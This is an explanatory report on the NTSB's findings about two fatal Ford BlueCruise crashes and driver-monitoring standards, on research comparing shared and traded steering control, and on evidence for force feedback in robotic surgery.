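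A look of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds is probably too short to notice a stopped car that the driver doesn't expect. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which people could spot an obvious hazard in under half a second of video when half the clips contained one, but missed 57% of hazards when only 1% of the clips did. A stopped car on a quiet highway at night is more like the rare hazards.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded a driver sitting upright, with both eyes open and facing forward. A single image from two seconds before the crash also shows a dark rectangular object in the driver's left hand, near the top of the steering wheel. To test how the system would respond to a phone there, investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car. When that person looked straight at a phone on top of the wheel, the software consistently recorded the gaze as on the windscreen.

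The investigators never got access to the driver's phone, so they could only infer that the driver was using it. The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB used a hospital test to estimate a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Cannabis may have added to the impairment. The camera evidence therefore can't show whether the driver was reading a phone or was too impaired to react to the road.

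The cars' own sensors gave little protection. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that it has never detected moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise trigger false braking. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but never called for braking. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to respond reliably to a stationary car when traveling at high speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the main safeguard in these conditions, but the software meant to monitor the driver reported no problem.

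### Causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that overreliance on BlueCruise led the San Antonio driver to become distracted, probably by the navigation system, and fail to respond. It listed the failure of the driver's car to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, which may be why the Honda had stopped in the centre lane.

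The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by the phone, that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's design, which let the car go that fast through a work zone.

In letters of 14 April, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars capable of partial automation. It wants systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and alert drivers through several channels early enough to limit the time they look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in new vehicles, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and limit speeding. It also repeated its call for all new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit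 their driving.

In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations. CarPro reports that Ford also distinguished the NTSB's suggestions for future designs from defects in how the current system works. Ford's statement is consistent with the findings only in that nothing in the monitoring system broke. The NTSB concluded that the system's design "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction" and listed several deficiencies in how Ford implemented BlueCruise.

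Ford also called alcohol a key factor in "these incidents". That is true of the Ford driver in Philadelphia, but police in San Antonio found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver there, and the NTSB ruled it out as a factor.

NHTSA has been running its own investigation of BlueCruise. In January 2025 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which CBT News describes as a necessary step before any recall decision.

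### What ratings and regulations ask for

IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024). One system, Teammate in the Lexus LS, was rated acceptable, two were rated marginal and 11 poor. The ratings also cover whether the driver confirms lane changes, whether the car accepts the driver's own steering, and whether the automation works with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking off.

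None of the tested systems met all the requirements for monitoring the driver. BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and the Mercedes-Benz tested had no monitoring camera. Only GM's Super Cruise met all the emergency requirements, including calling for help and keeping the automation off for the rest of the drive.

Ford's system nearly met the monitoring requirements and met all the requirements for attention reminders, although the Mach-E's overall rating was poor. In the reminder test that IIHS describes, the driver looks away continuously. The San Antonio driver kept glancing back, so a system could pass that test and still fail to detect a driver who does this.

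Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol addresses the pattern directly. The table compares the NTSB's summary of that protocol with the IIHS criteria and the software in the crashed cars.

| | BlueCruise in the crashed cars | IIHS ratings | Euro NCAP 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert when the driver keeps looking away | After 5 s | Through two channels within 10 s | After 3 s |
| Repeated short glances away | Not added up | – | Distraction once they total 10 s in any 30 s |
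| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | – | 2 s |
| Phone in the hand | Not detected on top of the wheel | Hands-free systems must detect a phone-sized block in the hands | Must detect phone use, including a phone held high on the wheel |
| If the driver doesn't respond | Slows to 10 km/h or stops | Third channel or slowdown within 20 s; slowdown by 35 s at the latest | – |

Under Euro NCAP's rules, the San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds of looking away would probably have triggered a further warning. Looking back at the road for two full seconds during that time might have prevented it, but the surviving data can't show whether the driver did so. None of the last three glances at the screen was long enough to trigger the three-second rule on its own.

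Ratings only reward carmakers for good monitoring, but the European Union requires it. New models have had to include a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction since 2024, and all new cars have had to include one since July 2026. The rule applies in manual driving as well as partial automation. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets approval rules for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not. The United States, where both crashes happened, has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring.

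### Do escalating alerts make drivers more attentive?

Drivers respond to escalating alerts. The Autopilot users nearly always reacted to the first reminder and learned to avoid the later stages. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, called such reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior" but said better safeguards were needed to make drivers more attentive.

A louder or earlier alert makes the driver respond faster, but it doesn't change which responses the sensor accepts. Autopilot accepted a small force on the wheel, and the Mach-E accepted a fifth of a second of looking ahead. The San Antonio driver must have looked up after the alert eight seconds before the crash, because the camera recorded no continuing alert in the last five seconds.

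Requiring drivers to look at the road for two seconds is closer to requiring real supervision, because they at least have time to see what is ahead. Drivers could still learn to look up for two seconds without thinking about the traffic. We can't tell from the two month-long studies whether they would, because the cars in both studies monitored only the hands. Penalties don't deter everyone quickly either, since the one driver was locked out 12 times in a month.

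The crashes are also a biased sample, because investigators look at the cases in which monitoring failed, while nobody records the times an alert made a driver look up and brake. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because their users often pay less attention (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). The studies of distraction support her claim about attention better than her claim about safety, because more distraction alone doesn't show how many crashes the systems cause or prevent.

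Crash statistics can't yet fill the gap. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, by Dnistran, reports that drivers have covered that distance with BlueCruise, but the current version is 1.4 and the crashed cars ran 1.0. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal, but the NTSB thinks such reports are probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when investigators called.

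## What happens when the driver and the automation steer together?

Drivers who share the wheel with the automation seem to catch its mistakes sooner than drivers who only watch it steer. In a 2026 simulator experiment, drivers who shared the wheel reacted faster when the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. But a wheel that pushes back is a nuisance when the driver wants a different path, and strong guidance in the wrong direction can be hard to overcome. Almost all the evidence comes from short simulator drives. The AI is meant to steer under the driver's supervision, but most of the experiments replace it with a simple program that follows a set path.

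### Taking turns or sharing

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the same wheel at the same time. A motor applies the automation's torque (turning force), which the driver feels, and the driver's torque also helps to set the car's course. Many other cars measure the driver's torque only as a sign of attention. In traded control, the driver and the automation steer at different times. The driver switches the automation on, watches it, and takes over when necessary, usually by turning the wheel.

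One car can combine shared and traded control. Lane-keeping assistance that nudges the wheel shares the steering, while adaptive cruise control trades control of the speed (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). Their article, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, is a debate that grew out of ten years of joint lectures. Abbink argues for shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

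### The automation as a spring

The simplest model treats the automation as a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the software has calculated:

wheel torque = driver's torque + stiffness × (automation's angle − actual angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, and the driver holds the wheel still at 10 degrees from the automation's angle. The spring pulls with 0.2 × 10 = 2 newton-metres, so the driver has to push back with 2 newton-metres. At the rim of a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a force of about 10.5 newtons, or roughly the weight of a litre of water. (This ignores friction and the forces from the tyres.)

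The spring's stiffness determines how much authority the automation has. At zero, the driver steers alone. If it is high enough, the driver can't move the wheel away from the automation's angle, and the car in effect steers itself. In between, a stiffer spring corrects the car's course more firmly but is harder to overrule when the automation is wrong. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) found that designers mostly seemed to choose the stiffness by trial and error.

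A designer can also cap the guidance torque. The Tokyo simulator in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) limited it to 5 newton-metres so that the driver could always override it. With the stiffness in the example, guidance would reach that cap at 25 degrees.

Real systems add more terms. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the pull towards the automation's angle with a torque that imitates the feel of the road and another that cancels the driver's input. The cancelling torque removes the driver's influence completely at an assistance level of 100 and falls to zero by level 60. At level 35, the automation can still get round the track by itself, but less well. At level zero, only the road feel remains.

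### The case for touch

Abbink and colleagues argue that problems arise when the person or the automation wrongly predicts what the other will do. A force on the wheel is continuous, whereas a warning sounds only after the car crosses some threshold, and a handover changes who is steering in an instant. The direction of the force shows the driver which way the automation is steering, and its size shows how far the two disagree. The driver can follow the force, resist it or stay relaxed, and keeps final control as long as the force is weak enough for a person to overcome.

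Drivers may also respond quickly to touch, because their muscles can react by reflex before they have thought about the signal. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment in which an obstacle suddenly appeared ahead and the wheel became easier to turn away from it, leaving the driver to choose a side. Drivers responded at least 0.1 seconds sooner than with ordinary steering, and crashed less. At 100 km/h, a car travels just under 3 metres in 0.1 seconds.

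In the torque model, the guiding force is zero when the driver and the automation choose the same angle, just as it is when the system is off. De Winter objects in the debate that a driver who follows the path closely, or holds the wheel loosely, may feel nothing and be mistaken about whether the system is on. Cars therefore still need a status light. As with a vibrating seat, the driver also cannot tell from the force alone why it was applied. A pull to the left could mean a bend, an obstacle or a software error.

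Abbink and colleagues acknowledged that most studies had compared shared control with manual driving rather than with automation, and had assumed that the automation was always right. They expected drivers who feel the automation's actions to keep their skills and catch errors more easily, but nobody had yet shown this.

### When the guidance is right

Correct guidance helps drivers stay in their lane, but sometimes only slightly. Abbink and colleagues report that in a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. De Winter and colleagues report that in a later simulator study on a narrow road, the average distance from the lane centre fell from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres.

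Drivers in that later study also went faster, averaging 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which gives the car about 15% more kinetic energy to lose in a crash. A gain of 1.3 centimetres does not make up for that. The study, *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, found no significant increase in speed when guidance faded out at high speed or came on only when the car was about to stray too far from the centre. Both versions still improved lane keeping, so designers can probably fix the speeding.

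People don't necessarily like the guidance that works best. In *Haptic feedback of front car motion can improve driving control* (Cheng, Geng and colleagues, 2024), 15 people steered a simulated car with a hand controller. A virtual spring, either soft or stiff, linked the controller to the movements of an expertly driven car in front. Only the stiff spring made their driving significantly smoother, but seven people liked it, compared with 12 who liked the soft one. At the highest speed, 54 km/h, neither spring reduced how often they left the road.

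Guidance could also adjust to the driver. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator, both attentive and distracted. The guidance either had a fixed strength or varied with muscle activity in the driver's forearm. Adaptive guidance led to less workload and a lower risk of leaving the lane than fixed guidance or manual steering. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel's movement. This did no harm because the guidance was correct, but a distracted driver might follow incorrect guidance in the same way.

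De Winter has a more basic objection to all these results. Automation already keeps a car in its lane more accurately than people do, so if accuracy were the aim, there would be no reason to involve the driver. On this view, shared control should be judged by how well it works when something goes wrong.

### When the two disagree

The driver and the automation can disagree even when there is no fault. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes conflicts over the manoeuvre, such as whether to overtake, from conflicts over which path to follow when both have chosen the same manoeuvre. It calculates the resulting torques with a simulated driver, so it does not show how a person would react to them.

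Griffiths and Gillespie put obstacles in the middle of the lane, where the guidance was steering. Drivers hit more of them with guidance than without it, and had to work harder at the wheel. The guidance was working as intended, but it had no information about the obstacles. Abbink and colleagues describe a later system that switched its target to the next lane when the driver pushed firmly enough. This felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and took less force when the indicator was on. Drivers could change lanes comfortably and keep the benefits of lane keeping.

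De Winter argues that predictions of what a driver intends will sometimes be wrong, so some conflicts are inevitable. De Winter also cites a survey of production cars in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because of discomfort. A driver who finds the wheel annoying may switch the assistance off and lose its benefit.

### When the guidance is wrong

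A 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, which de Winter uses in the debate, tested emergency steering around a pedestrian. The automation avoided the pedestrian, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. Drivers who shared control with it had some collisions even when it steered correctly, because their input could disrupt the manoeuvre. Strong guidance from the automation reduced those collisions but was harder for drivers to override when it was wrong.

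De Winter then calculates how many collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies if the automation is right in 99% of them and steers into traffic in the other 1%:

| Who steers | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
| --- | --- |
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control, strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control, weak guidance | 228 |

These totals combine the simulator results with an assumed failure rate, so they are not direct observations. They imply that drivers collided in about 5% of emergencies with strong guidance that was correct, and in 22% or 23% with weak guidance. The figure for automation alone follows from the assumed failure rate, because the experimenters had disconnected the steering wheel in that condition and the car crashed every time the automation was wrong and never when it was right.

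The comparison is therefore a good argument for automatic emergency manoeuvres, in which a driver has almost no time to contribute. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary partial automation, where the driver may have several seconds to notice an error and can steer to correct it.

### When the guidance stops

Guidance can also disappear without warning. In a 2008 experiment, a simulated sensor failed just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had let the automation steer ran off the road. De Winter argues that it is rare for a system to fail completely at the worst possible moment with a driver who doesn't know the system's limits.

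Drivers adapt to a steady pull on the wheel from the automation, and when it stops they may briefly steer as if it were still there. Stronger guidance tends to leave a larger after-effect. A driver who has just lost this guidance is worse prepared for a bend than one who has been steering alone, but better prepared than one who hasn't been steering at all.

Over months, drivers who always have help might also lose skill. De Winter points to research in which physically guiding people's movements often failed to help them learn and sometimes held them back. Reducing the help gradually may avoid this. Shen and colleagues trained people to drive a simulated racing circuit, and those whose guidance faded as they improved ended up driving better and more consistently than those who had full guidance throughout or none. Racing practice is very different from commuting, though, and carmakers are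 unlikely to withdraw a safety feature as a driver's steering improves.

### Steering towards a motorcyclist

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of control during a failure. Meaningful human control is the idea that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people involved, and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does. The study examined whether drivers' behaviour agrees with their feelings about control.

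Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel with force feedback. There were no pedals, and the simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane country road. Participants had to overtake slower vehicles using gaps in the oncoming traffic. After practising, each person drove once manually, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. Each drive lasted a little under two minutes.

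In the traded mode, any push on the wheel above 0.2 newton-metres, a tenth of the torque in the earlier example, switched off the automation's steering. The automation gradually resumed steering once the driver had eased off for more than a second. On every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might make dangerous mistakes.

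After each drive, participants rated statements about control, understanding, responsibility, safety and trust from 1 to 10. The differences in behaviour below are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
| --- | --- |
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 shorter |
| Driver's peak torque | 0.57 lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 longer |
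| Number of interventions | 1.37 more |
| Opposing torque, steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the automation's path | No reliable difference |
| Ratings of control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust | Higher |
| Ratings of responsibility and of the car understanding the driver | No reliable difference |

The way George and colleagues defined a reaction may have exaggerated the largest gaps between shared and traded control. With shared control, a reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the automation's, while with traded control they identified it by the automation's loss of authority. A hand on a wheel that starts to turn resists slightly before the driver notices anything, and drivers sharing the steering had more reason to keep a firm hold, so some of their fast reactions may have been passive. The study also defined an intervention differently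 in the two modes. Time to collision is a fairer test because it was defined the same way in both, and it also favoured shared control, though by a smaller margin (p = 0.03).

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive, but the data confirmed only one. The more the driver's torque and the automation's opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, so a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to how quickly they will respond. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge.

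In comments that help explain the ratings, participants said that gentle corrections felt like cooperation when they matched the driver's intentions, while forces against those intentions felt like losing control. One participant felt less responsible when shared control forced certain moves, and another felt less responsible when traded control left them with nothing to do at the wheel.

George and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Their traded mode had no warnings or takeover requests, which put it at a disadvantage compared with the systems in real cars. Their participants also met a failure on every automated drive, which gave them good reason to stay alert. An owner whose car has steered correctly for six months might stop resisting the wheel or thinking about it. De Winter and colleagues classify Volvo's Pilot Assist as haptic shared control, yet drivers in the month-long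 Volvo study were distracted more often when it was on.

### Cars that tolerate the driver's steering

Partial automation systems in production cars respond differently when a driver steers slightly within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) calls a system cooperative if it keeps working while the driver steers. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist are cooperative. Tesla's Autopilot switches off, and the driver has to reactivate it. GM's Super Cruise stops centring the car until the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and there can be a delay before it resumes.

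IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these four systems. The owners watched videos from the driver's viewpoint and said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel. The videos showed a clear road, a pickup with a trailer travelling right on the lane line, or the same pickup weaving in and out of its lane.

| Scenario | Owners of cooperative systems: would steer to one side | Owners of cooperative systems: would keep hands off the wheel |
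| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Pickup on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These percentages compare them with owners of the other two systems. They aren't the share of owners who would do each thing. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become reluctant to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards. That is plausible, but most owners in both groups believed their system stayed on when they steered. If the design does affect owners, it may be more through habit than knowledge.

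The survey can't show that the design caused the difference. Owners chose their cars, and people who like to stay involved may prefer certain brands. The cars also differ in their alerts, monitoring and advertising, and with only two systems in each group, any of these could produce the gap. Whether the system is hands-free is a less likely explanation, because each group includes one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel. The answers are also predictions about behaviour, from people who knew that the video was about to show them something. A stronger test would give drivers the same car, switch cooperative steering on for a random half of them, and record what they do with their hands.

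Letting the driver steer alongside the automation helps only if the driver has seen the hazard. Ford's BlueCruise is a cooperative system, but neither Ford driver steered away in the two fatal crashes of 2024.

### Which roads suit which kind of control

In the debate, Petermeijer proposes choosing between shared and traded control based on how complicated the road is and how early the car can detect its own limits. On a motorway, where the car can give plenty of notice or stop safely by itself, traded control works well. In busier surroundings, the car may not detect that it is about to fail, so a driver who is already steering can correct it sooner. In the most complicated city traffic, even shared control may have to switch off. Petermeijer presents this as a hypothesis, and the boundaries will change as automation improves.

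Petermeijer and colleagues also compared traded and shared control on a test track, using the same steering software to guide a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. With shared control, drivers could correct the path while the automation stayed on, but they had to push against the wheel. The drivers preferred shared control.

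Abbink would choose according to who is responsible. Abbink agrees that traded control is better once a carmaker accepts responsibility for what the automation does, because the driver can then do something else. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible throughout, and Abbink argues that the design should therefore keep the driver steering. De Winter answers that a driver who keeps steering also keeps making mistakes, and that human error still causes most road deaths. Petermeijer objects that comparing death rates doesn't settle the matter, since surveys suggest that people will accept self-driving cars only if they are considerably safer than human drivers.

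## Does restoring the sense of touch make robotic surgery safer?

Force feedback makes surgeons push and pull on tissue more gently, most clearly in laboratory tasks and among beginners, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces complications. The largest study in patients measured only how hard the instruments pressed, and a smaller study of recovery found no significant difference. Surgeons steer nearly all of these robots themselves, and the feedback doesn't need AI, which so far is mostly used to analyse recordings of operations.

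### How surgeons lost the feel of tissue

In open surgery, surgeons can feel the tissue with their fingers. In keyhole surgery, they feel it less clearly, through a long instrument. In robotic surgery, only electrical signals connect the console to the instruments. Unless the system sends the force back, the controllers feel the same whether an instrument is moving freely or pulling on an artery.

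Sending the sense of touch back to the surgeon is hard for several reasons. The instruments are only a few millimetres wide, and Abayazid (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics*, notes that any sensor near the tip has to survive repeated steam sterilisation at about 134 °C. Measuring force at the motors instead works poorly in most electric robots because too much of it is lost in the gears. Enayati, De Momi and Ferrigno, in *Haptics in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, add that the control loop is hard to keep stable.

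Surgeons have learned to judge force by eye, from how far the tissue stretches or dents. If they misjudge it, they can tear tissue or snap a thread. Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025) write in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* that steady tension is especially hard to see.

### From the sensor to the hand

The da Vinci 5, which Intuitive launched in the United States in 2024, offers instruments with force feedback. They work like this:

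1. The surgeon moves a controller, and the instrument follows until it meets tissue.
2. Strain gauges in the instrument's tip measure how hard it is pushing or pulling.
3. Software scales the force to a low, medium or high setting, unless the surgeon has turned the feedback off.
4. Motors in the controller push back against the surgeon's hand.

Touch feedback feels realistic only if the loop repeats about 1,000 times a second, whereas video needs only about 60 frames a second. Intuitive (2026) says surgeons can also follow the force on a display. It announced European approval of the instruments in September, and in October *Revealed* reported the first British operation with them (Macdonald, 2026).

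The da Vinci 5 measures pushing and pulling forces but not how tightly its jaws grip, so a surgeon using it can still crush tissue without feeling it. Saroa, a robot made by the Japanese company Riverfield, lets the surgeon feel the grip. Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function* that compressed air closes Saroa's jaws, so the robot can estimate the grip force from the air pressure and needs no sensor at the tip. The term "force feedback" therefore covers different forces on the two machines.

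### Faithful or stable

Ideally, the surgeon would feel exactly the force at the tip. Delay makes this risky. A common model treats whatever the instrument touches as a spring with some damping:

force on the hand = stiffness × depth + damping × speed

Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, there is no damping, and the signal takes 10 milliseconds. A hand moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 1 millimetre in that time, so the force lags 1 millimetre behind the hand's position. At a depth of 5 millimetres the surgeon should feel 5 newtons, but feels 4 on the way in and 6 on the way out. The controller therefore gives back more energy than the hand put in. If this keeps happening, the controller can start to vibrate or jerk, and the instrument inside the patient copies the movement.

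A standard safety rule, called passivity, requires that the system never give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what the user has put in. Engineers can meet it by weakening the feedback, which makes firm tissue feel softer, or by adding damping, which makes the hand controller feel sluggish. Some control systems track the energy and add damping only when necessary. Abayazid reports that people can still judge stiffness reliably with imperfect feedback if it is stable and preserves the differences between tissues.

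Strong force feedback is harder to keep stable over longer distances, because delays of tens of milliseconds can destabilise it. In remote surgery, the signal may take up to 100 milliseconds. The delay is much shorter when the robot is in the same room as its console.

### Vibration and virtual walls

Vibration feedback avoids much of this problem because a faint buzz barely moves the hand. VerroTouch, a research system for older da Vinci robots, picks up the vibrations of the instruments and replays them at the surgeon's fingertips. The surgeon can feel an instrument strike something hard or a taut thread release, but not a slow, steady pull. *Simulation training with haptic feedback of instrument vibrations reduces resident workload* (Gomez, Mat Husin and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in pigs in which VerroTouch detected and relayed vibrations for 82% of the surgeon's actions.

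Other devices press on the fingertips, or turn force into a sound or a picture. A virtual fixture is a boundary set in software. The controller resists when the surgeon tries to cross it, much as a lane-keeping system resists a driver. It can protect a nerve or keep a drill on its planned path without measuring force on the tissue, but only if the boundary is in the right place.

### Where AI comes in

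A robot has completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

AI has a clearer role in reviewing operations, the use closest to monitoring the surgeon. The da Vinci 5 records forces throughout an operation, and *First Japanese Experience of Robotic-Assisted Low Anterior Resection* describes using the robot with Case Insights, an AI-based analysis platform. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes AI that recognises instruments, anatomy and surgical actions in video.

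AI could also estimate force without a sensor, for example from video of the tissue deforming. Abayazid cites experiments in which feeling estimated forces helped people find about 30% more tumours than vision alone did, though the estimates may not have come from AI. But the surgeon would not be able to tell by feel if an estimate was wrong.

### What 56 papers found

Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023), in *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators*, pooled 56 papers with 768 participants. Each paper compared people using a surgical robot with and without touch feedback. In the table, a positive Hedges' g means participants did better with the feedback.

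| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average force | 0.83 | 0.63 to 1.03 |
| Peak force | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.87 |
| Completion time | 0.83 | 0.57 to 1.09 |
| Accuracy | 1.50 | 1.07 to 1.92 |
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.24 to 1.35 |

Most of these effects are large by the usual rule of thumb, but they depend heavily on the operator and the task. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

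| Participants or task | Effect on force | Effect on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No surgical training | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Medical training, at most a year's practice | 0.68 | −0.24* |
| Experts | 0.15* | 0.38* |
| Guiding a catheter | 1.72 | 2.07 |
| Grasping | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Stitching | 0.96 | 0.15* |
| Cutting | 0.16* | −0.18* |

(The paper's text gives 0.84 instead of 0.68 for the force effect in the second group.)

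Touch feedback probably helps most with catheters, because the surgeon steers them through blood vessels using X-ray or similar images, which show little about force. When cutting, the surgeon has a magnified three-dimensional view, which may be enough without touch feedback. Experts did become more accurate with feedback, but that finding comes from only two groups.

Feedback that pressed on the fingertips reduced force much less (0.36) than feedback that pushed back on the hand (0.96), and combining methods reduced it most (1.39). Virtual fixtures and feedback from real contact did not differ significantly in their effects on time or accuracy.

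Half of the force comparisons that reported participants' experience used people with no surgical training, so the averages are weaker evidence about practising surgeons than they seem. The pooled outcomes all measure how well someone did a task, and "success" mostly meant identifying tissue correctly by touch. Bergholz and colleagues conclude that lower forces and shorter times could "vastly improve patient safety", but they pooled no data on patients' complications or recovery.

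### The da Vinci 5 in the laboratory

*Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (Servais, Rashidi and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised study of 29 surgeons who had each done fewer than 50 robotic operations in the previous five years. Each surgeon did seven stitching exercises four times, on artificial materials and on pig bladder and aorta. The first round was a baseline without force feedback. In the other three, 15 surgeons had force feedback on the medium setting and 14 had none.

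Surgeons with feedback applied 1.96 newtons of force on average, compared with 2.53 for those without. They made half as many errors (0.44 per exercise against 0.88), including fewer frayed and broken threads. They were faster on the pig tissue, but not significantly faster overall. The two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly.

However, the feedback group already used less force at baseline, averaging 2.28 newtons against 2.73 in the other group. If the later averages leave out the baseline round, force fell by 0.32 newtons with feedback and by 0.20 without it, so feedback may account for only about 0.12 newtons of the reduction. The groups had also received different training beforehand, and learning about the force-sensing instruments may have made some surgeons more careful from the start.

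The reduction in errors is more convincing, because the groups did not differ significantly on errors at baseline. But coordinators counted the errors live, and nobody checked whether two observers would agree on the counts. Servais and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which make it easier for an improvement in the expected direction to reach significance. Staff at Intuitive co-wrote the paper.

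Intuitive's best-known figure is a reduction in force of up to 43%. It comes from a bench study, also funded by the company, in which 28 surgeons worked on models and tissue with the feedback on and off. According to Intuitive's product page, the force claim compares the high setting with no feedback during retraction (holding tissue out of the way). Average force in that task fell from 3.25 to 1.86 newtons. Peak force fell by 36% in retraction, 41% in dissection and 55% in stitching.

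Intuitive (2025) says the feedback reduced force regardless of the surgeon's experience, while Bergholz and colleagues had earlier found no significant reduction among experts. The findings are compatible because the Bergholz result came from only ten comparisons across a mix of devices, and its confidence interval includes a modest benefit.

### The da Vinci 5 in patients

*A pilot study on the impact of da Vinci 5's force feedback* (2025) compares recovery most directly. It reviewed 68 colon operations, all of which were done by one experienced surgeon, according to OR Manager. The surgeon used slightly less force on the high feedback setting (1.54 newtons against 1.85), but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither the time until the bowel worked again nor the length of hospital stay differed significantly between settings. Patients went home after 1.4 days on average,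 which left little room for improvement, and 68 operations are far too few to detect a change in rare complications.

Kneuertz and colleagues analysed many more operations, 444 on the chest by 73 surgeons, but measured only force. The median fell steadily with the setting:

| Feedback setting | Median force | Share of observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 1.79 N | 13% |
| Low | 1.67 N | 21% |
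| Medium | 1.45 N | 42% |
| High | 1.32 N | 24% |

These surgeons were experienced, with a median of 592 previous da Vinci operations, so the pattern suggests that experts may respond to feedback too. But they chose the settings themselves, and if some of them turned the feedback down for tasks that needed a strong pull, the table would look much the same even if the feedback had no effect. Several authors work at Intuitive or had used the system from early on.

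Two reports from 2026 add little evidence. Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026), in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, studied 13 rectal cancer operations by one surgeon. Average force on the instrument that held tissue steadily out of the way fell from 3.07 newtons with feedback off to 2.03 newtons with feedback on medium. The operations without feedback came first, so practice with the new robot could explain some of the drop. UroToday's *AUA 2026* (2026) describes 62 prostate operations, also by one surgeon. Six weeks after surgery, 68% of patients were continent, but there was no comparison group, so this result can't be credited to the feedback.

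The peak forces in the rectal study also look doubtful. Nishi and colleagues report typical peaks of 36 and 45 newtons without feedback, but Kneuertz and colleagues say the system doesn't quantify forces above 6.5 newtons. Surgeons reportedly exceeded that limit at most 0.0022% of the time in the chest operations, but 4.3% to 6.4% of the time in the Japanese rectal operation. Rectal surgery may need harder pulling, but a roughly 2,000-fold difference suggests that the studies used different definitions or that there is a mistake in the units.

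Larger studies are under way. Intuitive Surgical's *A Study to Understand the Utility of the Force Feedback Instruments* is designed to follow 200 patients. Its registry entry gave August 2026 as the completion date, but no results had appeared by early December. Every patient is due to have surgery with force-feedback instruments, so the study may not allow a clean comparison with surgery without them. Ohio State University, where Kneuertz works, is following more than 250 chest patients to study recovery and complications.

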